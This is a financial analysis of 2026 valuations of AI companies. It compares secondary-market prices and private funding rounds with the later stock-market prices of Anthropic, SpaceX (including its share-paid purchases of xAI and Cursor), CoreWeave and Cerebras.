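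Zheng and Wilkins estimate that direct resales of US startup shares came to $107.1 billion in the year to June 2026, but most of that figure is modelled, so it is weak evidence of a deep market. They could trace only $29.7 billion across all the startups they cover, made up of $19.1 billion in tender offers and $10.6 billion in trades on platforms and through brokers. The rest is an estimate of how many shares holders might be willing to sell. It relies on assumptions such as a 30% chance that a holder would sell a stake bought more than ten years ago and a 1% chance for a recent one. This part is between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total, depending on whether they include OpenAI and Anthropic.

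Trading is also concentrated, with the top five companies accounting for 50.3% of trading value on Hiive in the second quarter. For most other startups there may be no recent trade, and many buyers have no right to see the company's accounts.

### Are resale prices a better guide than round prices?

One clear advantage of resale prices is that they are newer than funding-round prices. In Forge's data, companies that last raised money in 2026 trade at a median of the round's price, and those that last raised in 2025 trade 5% below it. The median discount is 20% for companies whose last round was in 2024 and 59% for those whose last round was in 2021. Startups that have gone five years without a new round are often the ones that couldn't have raised money at a higher price, so the 59% discount partly reflects which companies remain in that group. Still, a fund that kept a 2021 price in its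 accounts would be ignoring what buyers now offer.

The last funding-round prices for OpenAI and Anthropic were only weeks or months old, which makes them a harder test of the resale market. Buyers of Anthropic's shares did well at predicting that its valuation would rise, but they anticipated less than half of the increase. Their bids in April implied a valuation of $600 billion, up from $380 billion in the February round, and in May investors valued the company at $900 billion before the new money.

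The April bids for OpenAI shares were a misleading guide to where the price was heading. Someone who bought at the April price would have had a paper gain of more than 60% by the autumn round. But buyers in April could hardly have foreseen the faster growth that began in June, and the autumn price is a doubtful measure of the shares' value because OpenAI struggled to fill that round.

Buyers may also have wanted a 10% discount without thinking the company was overvalued, because employees mostly sell common shares, which are worth less than the newest preferred ones. Resale buyers also have to cover commissions and the risk that the company blocks the deal. Anthropic's premium is therefore stronger evidence of buyers' views than the discount, since its buyers paid extra for shares with weaker rights. But they paid part of that premium just to get any shares, since so few holders would sell.

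Resale quotes therefore seem most useful for judging whether the price from an old funding round is now too high or too low, and much less useful for estimating what a large stake would sell for. Anthropic's listing in November, which let anyone trade its shares, was a stricter test of its resale quotes of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

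## Anthropic's private valuation and its stock market price

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a price close to what resale buyers had been paying in early September, when their offers implied a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about $1.38 trillion without the new money, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Shares cost 41% more than in the last private round in May, so this time the private price proved too low. The company, its seven co-founders and any staff who sold received cash from the listing, but no venture fund sold shares in the offering.

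### From $380 billion to $965 billion

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. On 28 May it raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. Subtracting the amount raised in each round gives pre-money valuations of $350 billion and $900 billion.

Reports of a 157% step-up, the rise in valuation from one round to the next, compare those two pre-money figures. This overstates what existing holders gained, because the $350 billion leaves out the $30 billion that arrived in February. Suppose nothing had changed at Anthropic by May except that it had that extra money in the bank. The May investors would have valued it at $380 billion before their own money and the share price would have stayed the same, yet the pre-money comparison would have shown a gain of almost 9%.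 The post-money valuation is the right starting point, because it covers everyone who held shares after the February round:

- 900 ÷ 350 = 2.57, a rise of 157%
- 900 ÷ 380 = 2.37, a rise of 137%

The price per share rose slightly less, by 127%, from $259.14 to $589.01 in Forge Global's records. The number of shares and options grew by about 4% between the rounds, probably through awards to staff.

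Some investors in the May round paid far less than $589.01 a share. According to Forge Global's breakdown, $59.5 billion bought 101 million shares at that price, while the other $5.5 billion bought 163 million shares at $20.93 and $50.48. About 8% of the money bought 62% of the new shares, which would be worth about $96 billion at $589.01 each. The same low prices appear in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds, so the cheaper shares probably came from older notes that converted on terms agreed years before. A fully diluted share count already includes such notes, so they shouldn't distort the step-up.

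Notes of this kind also added to Anthropic's reported losses. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes about $80 billion of the losses in the prospectus to the notes. As Anthropic's share price rose, the shares it owed to noteholders became more valuable, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. That loss involved no cash payment, and the company's cash flow for the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

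### Comparing share prices instead of valuations

Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September (Eastmoney, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分*, 2026). After adjusting for the split, the May price of $589.01 a share was $58.90, and the $83 offer price was 41% higher.

The headline valuation rose by more, 55%, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, because Anthropic had issued more shares. The May valuation implies about 16.4 billion shares after the split. The company sold another 1.42 billion in November, bringing the total to about 17.8 billion shares, worth $1.48 trillion at $83 each.

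Leaving out employees' options and unvested share awards understates the rise in Anthropic's valuation since May. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion outstanding shares in the amended prospectus, a count that excludes both. At $83 each, those shares are worth $1.09 trillion, only 13% above the May valuation, which included options. The day after the listing, with the shares at $91.24, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gave both a market capitalisation of $1.2 trillion and a fully diluted valuation of $1.7 trillion.

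As with OpenAI, dividing one valuation by another exaggerates an early investor's gain, more than fourfold for the May 2023 round:

| Round | Post-money valuation | Price per share, adjusted for the split | $1.5 trillion ÷ valuation | $83 ÷ price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.55 billion | $1.12 | 330 | 74 |
| March 2024 | $18.4 billion | $3.00 | 82 | 28 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | 24 | 15 |
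| September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

### The offer price and the first two weeks

Anthropic and its banks set the offer price after sounding out large investors, so it was itself a negotiated price. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) reported speculation about a $2 trillion valuation when the company published its prospectus on 26 October. AI shares then fell sharply. On 10 November Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, a range that *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) described as well short of the $2 trillion. Eight days later it priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83.

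Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, privately bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same $83 price. Unlike Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI's March round, these companies accepted a price that thousands of other buyers also paid, though their promise to invest may have encouraged some of those buyers.

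| Date | Share price | Compared with May's $58.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | 41% above |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 89% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 65% above |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 39% above |
| Later that week, lowest price | $73.85 | 25% above |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 81% above |
| Early December, latest price | $119.68 | 103% above |

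Anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by that evening, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic上市第四个交易日破发 七名创始人套现近20亿美元* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November, the fourth trading day, and closed below the offer price for the first time. One fund manager told Reuters that the offering had probably been overpriced, "like most IPOs".

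That changed in less than a week. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to their first close above $100, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and reached $123.18 on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68 as a closing price, but it appeared before trading ended that day, so the figure must be either the previous day's close or an intraday price.

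Even the lowest price of those two weeks was 25% above what the May investors had paid.

### Why the private price was lower

Revenue growth seems to explain most of the gap. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and $47 billion in late May, according to the PitchBook analyst note *Anthropic* by Rolfes (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualised.

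| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, at $83 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Between May and the listing, annualised revenue rose 43% and the share price rose 41%. The two revenue figures are not directly comparable, because the May figure is the company's run rate at one moment, while the November figure is a whole quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The second method gives a lower number for a growing company, so the listing price was probably no higher relative to sales than the May price. This suggests that the May investors paid a reasonable price and the business then grew.

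In July, resale buyers were already paying 24% above the May price, which growth doesn't explain. Anthropic chose its investors in May, and a company that does this may accept a lower price than the most eager outsider would pay. Three of those investors, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, make the memory chips that AI computing needs, so a lower price may have helped to secure supplies. It also reduces the risk of an embarrassing listing below the last round. Anthropic had enough cash to be patient. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October, out of $141 billion raised.

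Contract terms should have made the May shares worth more than the public ones, since the May investors received preferred shares and the public bought common ones. But Forge Global lists only standard terms for the May round, with a liquidation preference equal to the amount invested and the same rank as earlier rounds. That protection was probably worth little in a company about to go public.

The small number of shares on sale explains the price after the listing better than it explains the offer price. The public bought 1.127 billion shares, about 8% of those outstanding. That was about 6% of the fully diluted count, almost the same proportion as investors bought at the full price in May. The main difference was that far more people could trade the shares sold in the listing.

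Index funds probably made the shortage worse. The index provider MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close on 30 November, and funds that track them have to buy whatever the price. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). The 15.9% rise came on the day of the change, but the shares kept rising afterwards, so index buying can't be the whole reason.

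An overheated market is a poor explanation of the $83 price, because the AI market was falling when Anthropic set it. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of the listing, and SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 14.5% in Tokyo the next day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Overheating is a more plausible explanation of the $119.68 price, which values the company at about $2.1 trillion fully diluted, or 32 times annualised third-quarter revenue. Revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The shares have also passed $116, the average target of the five analysts who rated them a buy on the first day.

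The May price may also have been too high, and the public price more so. Rolfes thought in June that $965 billion was demanding. He calculated that for an investor to earn 12% a year at that price, Anthropic would need to generate $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, assuming that cash flow eventually grows 3% a year. If 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, about seven to nine times the $50 billion run rate that Anthropic expected by the end of June. In his central scenario, revenue reached only $250 billion to $350 billion, and the company was worth $550 billion to $875 billion.

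If Rolfes's figures are scaled up in proportion, a $1.5 trillion valuation needs revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030. After the listing, he told Reuters that the growth plan was "largely priced in". His estimates depend heavily on the assumed margins, and his most optimistic scenario supported a valuation of up to $1.65 trillion. Still, a higher public price doesn't prove that the private valuation was too low, because both could be too high.

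### Who has been paid

| Holder | Cash from the listing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $117.6 billion, before fees |
| Seven co-founders | $1.96 billion, before fees |
| Employees | whatever they sold of the 10% allowance |
| Venture funds and other private investors | nothing from the offering itself |

Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, 2% of the total. At $83 a share, these sales raised $1.96 billion, which matches Caixin's report that the seven co-founders raised nearly $2 billion between them. An equal split would be $280 million each, and Dina reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, each sold slightly more than that. Evidently, the co-founders sold equal amounts and no fund sold shares.

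Anthropic's founders jointly hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). They can therefore sell their other shares without losing control.

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, when the price never fell much below $97. In the amended prospectus, their options and share awards covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232 billion at the offer price before subtracting the cost of exercising the options, and a tenth of that would be $23 billion. The amount they were allowed to sell could be smaller, since many awards haven't vested, or larger, since some employees also own shares outright.

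Everyone else has to wait to sell. The amended prospectus sets later dates on which more restricted shares may become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the last restrictions run for the usual six months or so, they will end around the middle of May 2027.

Until then, funds have only a paper valuation, though it now changes with the share price. A fund that put $100 million into the September 2025 round could have valued its stake at $524 million at the low point in late November and $849 million about a week later. If it hadn't sold any shares, its DPI on the holding was zero on both dates. Many funds will use the 31 December price in their annual accounts, and most US funds will have to use it in full unless they adopt the new rule on sale restrictions early.

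The funds also can't count on selling at that price. More than 12 billion shares are outside the offering. At $83 they were worth about $1 trillion, roughly eleven times what the public bought in the largest listing on record. Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of the company (Dina, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, 2026) and may not want to sell. But venture funds eventually have to return money to their limited partners, so many of their shares will probably reach the market once the restrictions end.

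### The stake that FTX's estate sold in 2024

FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021, the year before the exchange failed, and ended up with roughly 8% of the company. Its bankruptcy estate sold the whole stake to institutional buyers in 2024, long before the listing, for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

The 8% stake and the $884 million don't quite match. Anthropic was valued at $18.4 billion in March 2024, which would make 8% worth almost $1.5 billion. It seems more likely that the $884 million covers only part of the stake, about three-fifths at the price other investors paid that month, than that the estate accepted a very large discount.

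At that price, $30 before the split, $884 million bought about 29.5 million shares, which are now 295 million. Later prices would have valued them as follows:

| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the 295 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, assumed sale price | $3.00 | $884 million |
| March 2025 round | $5.61 | $1.7 billion |
| February 2026 round | $25.91 | $7.6 billion |
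| May 2026 round | $58.90 | $17.4 billion |
| November 2026, offer price | $83.00 | $24.5 billion |
| Early December 2026 | $119.68 | $35.3 billion |

A full 8% stake in March 2024, about 491 million shares after the split, would have been worth $41 billion at the offer price. The number of shares has roughly tripled since then, so the stake would have shrunk to about 2.7% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion.

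The estate sold too early by any of these measures, but it had little reason to wait. Its job was to turn assets into cash for creditors, and a year after the March 2024 round the price had not yet doubled. Nearly all of the gain came later and went to buyers who had taken the risk that the price would not rise.

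## SpaceX, xAI and Cursor, where the exit was paid in shares

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought two AI companies in 2026 for a combined $310 billion in its own shares. Data providers count each purchase as an exit at its full price, but the sellers could get cash only by selling their SpaceX shares.

### How a share swap becomes an exit

PitchBook and the NVCA define an exit as the first majority liquidity event for a company's shareholders, either a listing or the purchase of most of its equity. They record a purchase at the reported price, whether the buyer pays in cash or in shares.

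Suppose a fund paid $10 million for a stake in a startup and now marks it at $30 million. A larger company buys the startup, and the fund receives shares in the buyer worth $50 million. The exit statistics rise by $50 million and the fund's TVPI on the holding rises from 3 to 5, but its DPI is still 0. If the buyer's shares fall 40% before the fund sells, the fund collects $30 million and ends with a DPI of 3, while the exit statistics still show $50 million.

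If an acquisition contract fixes the number of shares the sellers receive, they gain or lose with the buyer's share price from the day they sign. If it fixes the dollar value, the buyer issues more shares when its price falls, so the sellers bear the price risk only from closing. SpaceX bought xAI for a fixed number of shares and Cursor for a fixed dollar value.

### xAI: one man on both sides

SpaceX's merger with xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X, took effect on 2 February 2026. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion. The combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*, so xAI's holders received about a fifth of the combined company.

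Musk controlled both companies. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and no outside bidder tested either price. In a share swap, each side's share of the merged company depends only on the ratio of the two prices. If the merger had priced SpaceX at $500 billion and xAI at $125 billion, xAI's holders would have received the same fifth of the merged company, but the recorded exit would have been half as large.

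Press reports put xAI's last private round, in January, at a valuation of about $230 billion, so the merger price was roughly 9% higher. SpaceX's valuation had risen more, from a reported $800 billion in a December 2025 sale of insiders' shares to $1 trillion in the merger. At the earlier valuations, xAI's holders would have received 22% of the combined company instead of 20%. Although the dollar price rose, they accepted a slightly lower price relative to SpaceX than private investors had just paid.

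The merger of SpaceX and xAI accounted for 72% of the value of all US venture-backed exits in the first quarter. Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz, the other of the quarter's two largest exits, brought the combined share to 81.2%. Google paid cash for Wiz, while xAI's investors received shares. The NVCA report describes the xAI deal as more a consolidation of affiliated assets than a traditional acquisition.

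SpaceX's accounts similarly present its merger with xAI as a reorganisation within one group. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates SpaceX's past results to include xAI, because both businesses were under common control.

In the February deal, investors swapped their xAI shares for shares in SpaceX, which was still private, so they hadn't yet exited in any practical sense. xAI had also paid in shares when it bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, so investors in X went through two acquisitions in ten months without receiving cash from either. When SpaceX listed in June, exit statistics counted xAI a second time, as part of SpaceX.

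### The June listing and the share price since

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, selling 555.6 million shares at $135 to raise $75 billion. The banks' option to buy more shares took the total to $86.2 billion. The offer price valued the company at $1.78 trillion, according to *SpaceX Update*, a PitchBook research note (Granda, 2026). The commonly quoted figure of $1.7 trillion leaves out the money raised in the offering.

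Comparing the listing with the merger requires a merger price per share. Press reports in February put it at $526.59 per SpaceX share, or $105.32 after the five-for-one split in May. The prospectus supports this figure. Dividing the $1.25 trillion merger price by the roughly 12.5 billion shares outstanding just before the listing gives $100, or $111 without the 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk receives only if he meets certain targets.

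| Date (2026) | SpaceX share price | Compared with the merger price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32 | – |
| 12 June, offer price | $135.00 | 28% above |
| 12 June, first trade | $150.00 | 42% above |
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | 53% above |
| 15 June, close | $192.46 | 83% above |
| Peak, days after the listing | $211 | 100% above |
| 5 August, close | about $108 | 3% above |
| 6 August, close | $114.92 | 9% above |
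| 18 November | $143.50 | 36% above |
| 20 November | $127.79 | 21% above |

Fortune (2026) reported that the shares lost about half their value between the June peak and early August, and that quarterly revenue was well above analysts' forecasts. Granda had expected swings of 20% to 30%, because only 4.2% of the shares were on the market at first and individual investors had received about 30% of the offering.

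By 20 November the price was 5% below the offer price. International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy SpaceX Stock?* (2026) attributes this to worries about debt and heavy AI spending, and to a wider fall in technology shares. Figures from the forecasting site FutureSearch imply a similar price, about $127, on 25 November.

### When holders could sell

Most early investors and employees agreed to a lock-up that ends in stages. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026) set out the schedule:

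| Release | Part of each holding |
|---|---|
| After second-quarter results (6 August) | 20% |
| 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135 days after the listing | about 7% each time |
| After third-quarter results | 28% |
| About 8 December | whatever remains |

Holders could have sold another 10% in August if the shares had traded at $175.50 or more, which is at least 30% above the offer price. They traded far below that, so about 17% should remain for December. FutureSearch's share counts fit this reading, with 911.5 million shares freed on 6 August, about 1.3 billion on 22 October and up to 797.6 million due on 8 December.

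Musk's terms are stricter, and his stake of about 6.4 billion shares, nearly half the company, stays locked until about 13 June 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that large investors also fall outside the ordinary schedule. Granda projects that about 40% of all shares can be sold by day 180 and 98% once Musk's shares are released. Musk's stake accounts for about 49 points of that 58-point increase, and those large investors probably hold most of the rest.

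The shares rose 6.1% on 6 August, the day of the first release, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, but they had dropped nearly 14% the day before as traders prepared for insiders to sell. The October release coincided with a fall of roughly 9%. When lock-up dates are published, other investors can sell first, so a fund can lose money on an expected release before it's allowed to sell.

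By early December, a holder on the ordinary schedule could have sold about 83% of a stake. Together, such holders could have sold about 3.8 billion shares, six times as many as the public bought in June. Venture funds report distributions privately to their limited partners, so there is no public total for the cash or shares they passed on from SpaceX. The NVCA expected the money to reach more investors than usual because of SpaceX's size and because many had bought in through secondary sales.

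### Cursor: a fixed price in floating shares

Cursor is an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, a San Francisco startup founded in 2022. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Anysphere with computing power and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion in shares. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, *Space Exploration Technologies*, walking away from the deal would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, consisting of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for deferred services. After its listing, SpaceX would have had to pay that in cash, while buying the company required almost no cash.

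On 16 June, four days after listing, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. Fortune (2026) argued that the deal had in theory cost Musk almost nothing, because SpaceX's market value had risen by many times $60 billion since the listing. International Business Times' *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist* quotes Granda calling the shares a "premium currency".

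That argument looked much weaker by August. The contract set the number of shares using SpaceX's average closing price over the seven trading days before completion, so the June surge didn't make the purchase any cheaper. The $60 billion price equalled about 312 million shares at the closing price on 15 June but closer to 460 million at the price that applied in August, and SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the extra dilution.

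*SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists share counts that can be used to estimate SpaceX's August share price. Cursor's shareholders received 389.3 million SpaceX shares, and staff with vested stock units received another 1.8 million before tax. SpaceX also replaced 29.1 million unvested units and 44.4 million options with its own. If all of these counted towards the $60 billion, and the options had low exercise prices, the average price was about $130 a share.

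At that price, the 389.3 million shares were worth about $51 billion. Most of the other $9 billion was in awards that staff had yet to earn or options they had yet to exercise. The $60 billion therefore overstates what Cursor's investors and other shareholders received at closing, much as a private valuation does when it counts every employee option.

Cursor's last private round was a $2.3 billion Series D in November 2025, according to the news pages of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Press reports put its valuation at $29.3 billion, so SpaceX paid about twice as much nine months later. Cursor had about $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from business customers in June, and the price was 23 times that. This price is better evidence of value than xAI's, because Cursor was an independent company and could have refused. But SpaceX was going to supply the computing power that Cursor said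 it lacked, and a buyer with that advantage may get better terms.

### What $1 million of each deal became

An investor whose xAI shares were worth $1 million at the merger price received 9,495 SpaceX shares, adjusted for the split. An investor whose Cursor shares were worth $1 million when that purchase closed received about 7,690.

| Value of the SpaceX shares | Former xAI holder | Former Cursor holder |
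|---|---|---|
| At the agreed price ($105.32 and about $130) | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| At the June offer price ($135) | $1.28 million | $1.04 million |
| At the June peak ($211) | $2.00 million | not yet a holder |
| At the 20 November price ($127.79) | $1.21 million | $0.98 million |

The xAI holder couldn't have sold any shares at the June peak. On the ordinary lock-up schedule, 83% of the shares could be sold by 20 November, and selling all of those that day would have raised $1.01 million before tax. That would have returned the agreed value in cash, with 17% of the shares still to sell. The Cursor figure assumes that the holder was free to sell.

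Investors in the last private rounds of both xAI and Cursor were ahead on paper. The November price gives xAI's investors about 1.3 times their money, measured against the reported January valuation. Cursor's Series D investors had about twice their money, before any dilution from staff awards.

### Whether these deals should count

Excluding share-funded deals from exit figures would be inconsistent, because a listing also pays existing investors nothing on the first day, as Anthropic's venture investors found in November, yet everyone calls it an exit. Cursor's investors ended up with shares that trade on Nasdaq. A fund that can sell such shares but keeps them has made a new investment decision, and any later loss comes from that decision, not the acquisition.

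Share prices can also rise, and at every closing price in the table above, including the August low, former xAI holders held shares worth more than they were promised in the merger. They also gained a stake in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, which earns far more cash than an AI laboratory. For a fund worried about xAI's prospects, that diversification might be worth more than a modest difference in price.

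The rise in SpaceX's shares doesn't confirm that xAI was worth $250 billion. Granda valued the rocket and satellite businesses at roughly $1.5 trillion in June. SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares after the Cursor purchase, worth $1.73 trillion at the November price. Subtracting Granda's figure leaves about $230 billion for everything else, which is less than the $310 billion SpaceX paid for xAI and Cursor. The calculation is rough because the value of the rocket and satellite businesses has probably changed since June.

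A fairer measure would value each deal on the day its sellers could first sell. If Cursor's holders faced no restriction, that was the closing date in August, and the $51 billion in issued shares is a reasonable figure. For most xAI holders it was 6 August, when the first fifth of their shares could be sold, at $114.92, about 9% above the merger price. By this measure, the February figure counted the xAI deal too early but did not overstate its value. Musk's own xAI shares would not count until June 2027, and would be valued at SpaceX's share price then.

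## Other AI companies that listed, and their last private price

At least four AI companies have listed in the United States since January 2025 at valuations above $20 billion, and none clearly sold shares to the public below its last private price. Two have since fallen to about that price or lower. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was back at about $40 a share in November 2026, roughly what private buyers paid in late 2024. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, was 7% below its last private price.

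### Which companies count

The table covers companies that were private before 2025, do a large part of their business in AI models, chips or computing, and have since listed on a US exchange at a fully diluted valuation of at least $20 billion. Companies of that size that prepared a listing in any country and then withdrew or delayed it are also included, because a list of only successful debuts would bias the comparison in favor of private valuations. They come after the table because they have no listed price.

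| Company | Listed | Last private price | Listing price | First close | Price at the end of the lock-up | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | roughly $40 | $40 | $40.00 | about $97 | about $40 (20 November) |
| Cerebras | May 2026 | $89.02 | $185 | $311.07 | about $90 | $82.67 (20 November) |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $105.32 (xAI merger) | $135 | $160.95 | $114.92 at the first release; the last is due about 8 December | $127.79 (20 November) |
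| Anthropic | November 2026 | $58.90 | $83 | $97.17 | most holders still locked up | $119.68 (early December) |

The threshold leaves out Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at about $6.5 billion each. Both listed above their last private valuations, which press reports put at about $3.5 billion for Zhipu and $4.2 billion for MiniMax. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the first day, from HK$116.20 to HK$131.50, and MiniMax's more than doubled, from HK$165 to HK$345.

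### CoreWeave's round trip

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them to AI developers. Investors valued it at $19 billion in May 2024, and a resale of existing shares that autumn valued it at $23 billion. It planned to sell shares at $47 to $55 each when it listed in March 2025, but cut the price to $40 and raised $1.5 billion. That price valued the company at about $23 billion fully diluted, roughly the same as in the last private sale.

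The shares ended their first day at $40 and reached $187 in June 2025. Only 11% of them could trade at first, according to Wccftech, and borrowing them cost so much that few people could sell short. Private investors could not sell at the peak because their shares were still locked up.

The lock-up ended for about 84% of CoreWeave's main class of shares in mid-August 2025. The price had already dropped by about a third in the two days after the company reported results. JPMorgan sold blocks of 5 to 6 million shares for holders at about $97 a share. Including sales by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the total may have reached 18 million shares, worth about $1.7 billion at that price, which is more than CoreWeave raised in its listing. Someone who had bought at about $40 in late 2024 and sold at $97 got back about 2.4 times their money.

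Holders who waited did much worse. *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%*, published in November 2026, describes a fall from $53.13 to about $40 within a single week, and 每日经济新闻's *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026) reports that the shares dropped below the $40 listing price on 20 November. Weak demand for its services doesn't seem to have caused the fall. In August, CoreWeave had announced a $104 billion order backlog, and its shares had jumped by as much as 16% in after-hours trading.

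CoreWeave's debt makes its shares unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. It paid 9% or more on bonds it sold in 2025, and it must keep borrowing to buy the chips it needs to fill its backlog, so higher rates reduce the profit on orders it has already won. Debt also makes the shares rise or fall by a larger percentage than the business does. If a business is worth $60 billion and owes $40 billion, its shares are worth $20 billion. A 10% fall in the value of the business, to $54 billion, cuts the shares to $14 billion, a loss of 30%.

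Borrowing costs can't fully explain the fall in value, because companies with far less debt also lost value that autumn. Nvidia's shares were about 29% below their October peak on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

### Cerebras, from $89 to $386 and back

Cerebras builds a processor from an entire silicon wafer. According to its prospectus, it sold shares in its recent private rounds at $14.66 in 2024, $36.23 in September and October 2025, and $89.02 in January and February 2026. Between the last two rounds, OpenAI signed a contract for computing capacity that Cerebras values at more than $20 billion, which probably explains much of the price increase.

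In December 2025 the company bought 2.2 million shares from employees for $78.1 million, at the autumn price of $36.23 a share. A month later it was selling new shares at almost two and a half times that price.

Cerebras raised $5.55 billion at $185 a share when it listed in May, and investors had asked for more than 20 times the shares on offer, according to Quartz (2026). That price valued the company at $56.4 billion fully diluted. The banks had first proposed $115 to $125 a share, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. The shares opened at $350 and closed that day 68% above the listing price. They also reached $386.34, still their record. By 24 June they had fallen below $185, according to 东方财富网's *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026).

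The lock-up ended in stages, with different terms for staff and funds:

| Release | Ordinary employees | Funds and other outside holders |
|---|---|---|
| First two trading days | 15% | none |
| After first-quarter results | none | 15% |
| After second-quarter results | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 19 August, 2 and 16 September | 6.7% each time | 6.7% each time |
| 30 September, 14 and 28 October | 8.9% each time | 8.9% each time |
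| 9 November | the remaining 21.5% | the remaining 21.5% |

Half of the employees' 15% depended on the shares closing more than 33% above the listing price on the first day, which they easily did. Ordinary staff could therefore sell a small part of their holdings near the peak price, while the venture funds had to wait for the first-quarter results.

The shares closed at about $90 on 6 November, the last trading day before the final release, and at $101 on 11 November. They were at $97.75 the next day, after the company reported results (Wilder 2026, *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Issues Earnings Results*), and had dropped to $82.67 by 20 November (Earnings Feed, *CBRS*). The share price at the final release was therefore almost exactly that of the last private round, and it fell below that level less than two weeks later.

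An investor's return depended on how soon it sold. A fund that bought in early 2026 at $89.02 could have sold 38.4% of its shares by 19 August. At $196 a share, about the price around that time, those sales would have recovered 85% of its money. Selling the rest at $82.67 would have brought its DPI on the holding to 1.4. A fund that sold all its shares at $82.67 on 20 November would have had a DPI of 0.93.

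Cerebras insiders sold shares earlier. Sean Lie, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, sold 710,247 shares at an average of $207.86, for about $147.6 million, according to InsiderTrades' *Sean Lie Sells 16,293 Shares of Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock*. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes the fall in the share price as bad news for staff who had held on.

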